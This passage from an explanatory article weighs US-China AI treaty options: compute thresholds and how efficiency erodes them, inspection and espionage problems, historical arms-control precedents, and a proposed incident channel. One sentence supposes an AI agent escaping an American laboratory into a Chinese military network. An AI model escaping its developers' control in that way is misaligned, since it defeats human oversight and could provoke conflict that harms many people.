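But the number falls as technology improves or if the developer is patient. Each row in the next table includes the changes from the rows above it.

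| Change | Chips needed for an equally capable model |
|---|---|
| Starting point: 90 days | 32,000 |
| Chips become four times as fast | 8,000 |
| Better methods need a quarter of the operations | 2,000 |
| The developer takes a year instead of 90 days | 500 |

A government could fit 500 chips in an ordinary building. The better methods would also reduce the run to 2.5 × 10²⁵ operations, so it would no longer cross the threshold. A treaty limit would weaken every year unless the two countries kept lowering it, and each reduction would require inspectors to find smaller sites.

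Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) accept this drawback in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They propose that a coalition led by the United States and China ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations. A run of that size would need only about 320 of the chips in the first row for 90 days. Their plan would therefore cover any group of chips more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100s, and would also restrict some research. It would be much harder to evade than a limit on the largest runs, but it would put inspectors in many more buildings.

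### What sceptics expect to go wrong

Sceptics doubt that inspectors would find every site. Iran secretly built a uranium enrichment plant inside a mountain at Fordow, but Western governments found it before it began operating and revealed it in 2009. An AI site might be harder to catch, because it might be quicker to build and need less unusual equipment. A government could also split a training run between several ordinary data centres.

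Software is an even harder problem. A developer can improve an existing model by giving it better tools or more time to work on each problem, without a large new training run. AI agents now do a growing share of AI research, and they can search for better methods using computers that already serve legitimate purposes. Inspectors who knew where every chip was could still miss this work. A limit on training would slow one important source of progress but leave others unrestricted.

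Distrust makes both problems worse, because any inspector could be a spy. In 1999 American officials acknowledged that the United States had used UN weapons inspections in Iraq as cover for its own intelligence work. China would have good reason to suspect the same of American inspectors who asked to enter its data centres. On the American side, Bessent said after Shenzhen that the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models was for American laboratories to stay ahead.

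Mahmood adds a historical objection. The main nuclear arms treaties set equal limits for two roughly equal powers, and Mahmood finds no case in which two unequal states agreed to limits on a critical technology that took away the leader's advantage or held back the other state's development. The United States is well ahead in computing power. By Mahmood's figures, China's domestic production of AI computing power is only about 4% of America's.

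In a 1972 agreement, the United States let the Soviet Union keep more missile launchers because the United States was ahead in other ways. In 1922 Japan accepted a smaller limit on battleships than Britain and the United States, but it left the treaty system in the 1930s. Unequal countries can therefore agree on limits, but the weaker one may not accept them for long. If an AI agreement froze a two-year American lead, China might not accept it for long either.

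### The case for smaller deals

Optimists reply that the two governments can cooperate on some dangers without limiting the race. MacCarthy and Schonander (2026), in *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, want the dialogue limited to exchanging technical practices on cyber threats, misuse of AI for weapons, and unreliable systems. It would exclude export controls, open-source policy and Chinese access to American models. They also want each delegation to combine senior officials with technical experts, because the 2024 talks in Geneva stalled. Xiao, of Tsinghua University in Beijing, similarly argues for practical cooperation alongside competition.

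Cooperation against criminals and terrorists is promising because neither government wants a private group to use AI to make a pathogen or attack a bank, and neither loses much if the other prevents it. American and Chinese developers could warn each other about ways around their models' safeguards, as members of the Frontier Model Forum already do among themselves. This would not require inspectors, because a government that ignored such a warning would mostly endanger itself.

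Reporting accidents is also in both countries' interests. If an AI agent escaped from an American laboratory and entered a Chinese military network, China might mistake it for an attack. A quick American warning could prevent retaliation, although China would still have to decide whether to believe it. In 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed on rules to prevent dangerous encounters between their warships and aircraft. The agreement helped reduce such incidents while both navies continued to compete.

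These arguments are convincing for the incident channel, which could be useful even if the two countries agree on nothing else. ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) quotes Wang Zichen, of a Beijing think tank, who saw the emphasis on working-level contacts and crisis management as an effort to make stability more durable. But small deals would not slow frontier development, and they do not necessarily lead to larger ones. The naval agreement came only one day before the first limits on nuclear missiles, so it can hardly have led to them.

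### Signs that a binding deal is near

Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami. In Shenzhen they also agreed to draw up an action plan for a relationship of "strategic stability", which could cover AI. Trump still rejects global rules, and China has its own World AI Cooperation Organization, so a deal would probably begin between the two governments alone. These developments would be better evidence of one than another friendly meeting:

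1. Both governments publish the same text, with the same name for the technology and the same promises.
2. They name the offices that run the incident channel, define a serious incident and hold a drill.
3. They exchange figures for their advanced chips and large data centres, even if they cannot yet check them.
4. American officials offer to relax some chip controls in return for inspections, or Chinese officials ask for such an exchange.
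5. Each country gives a regulator the legal power to stop a training run, since a government cannot keep a promise that its companies are free to ignore.
6. Inspectors from each country test their methods at a data centre in the other.

None of these had happened publicly by early December 2026. The trial inspection would probably mean the most, because it would require each government to let the other's experts into a sensitive site. The United States and the Soviet Union did something similar in 1988, when scientists from each country measured a nuclear explosion at the other's test site. In 1974 the two governments had signed a treaty limiting the size of such tests, but it did not take effect until 1990, after they had agreed on how to check compliance.
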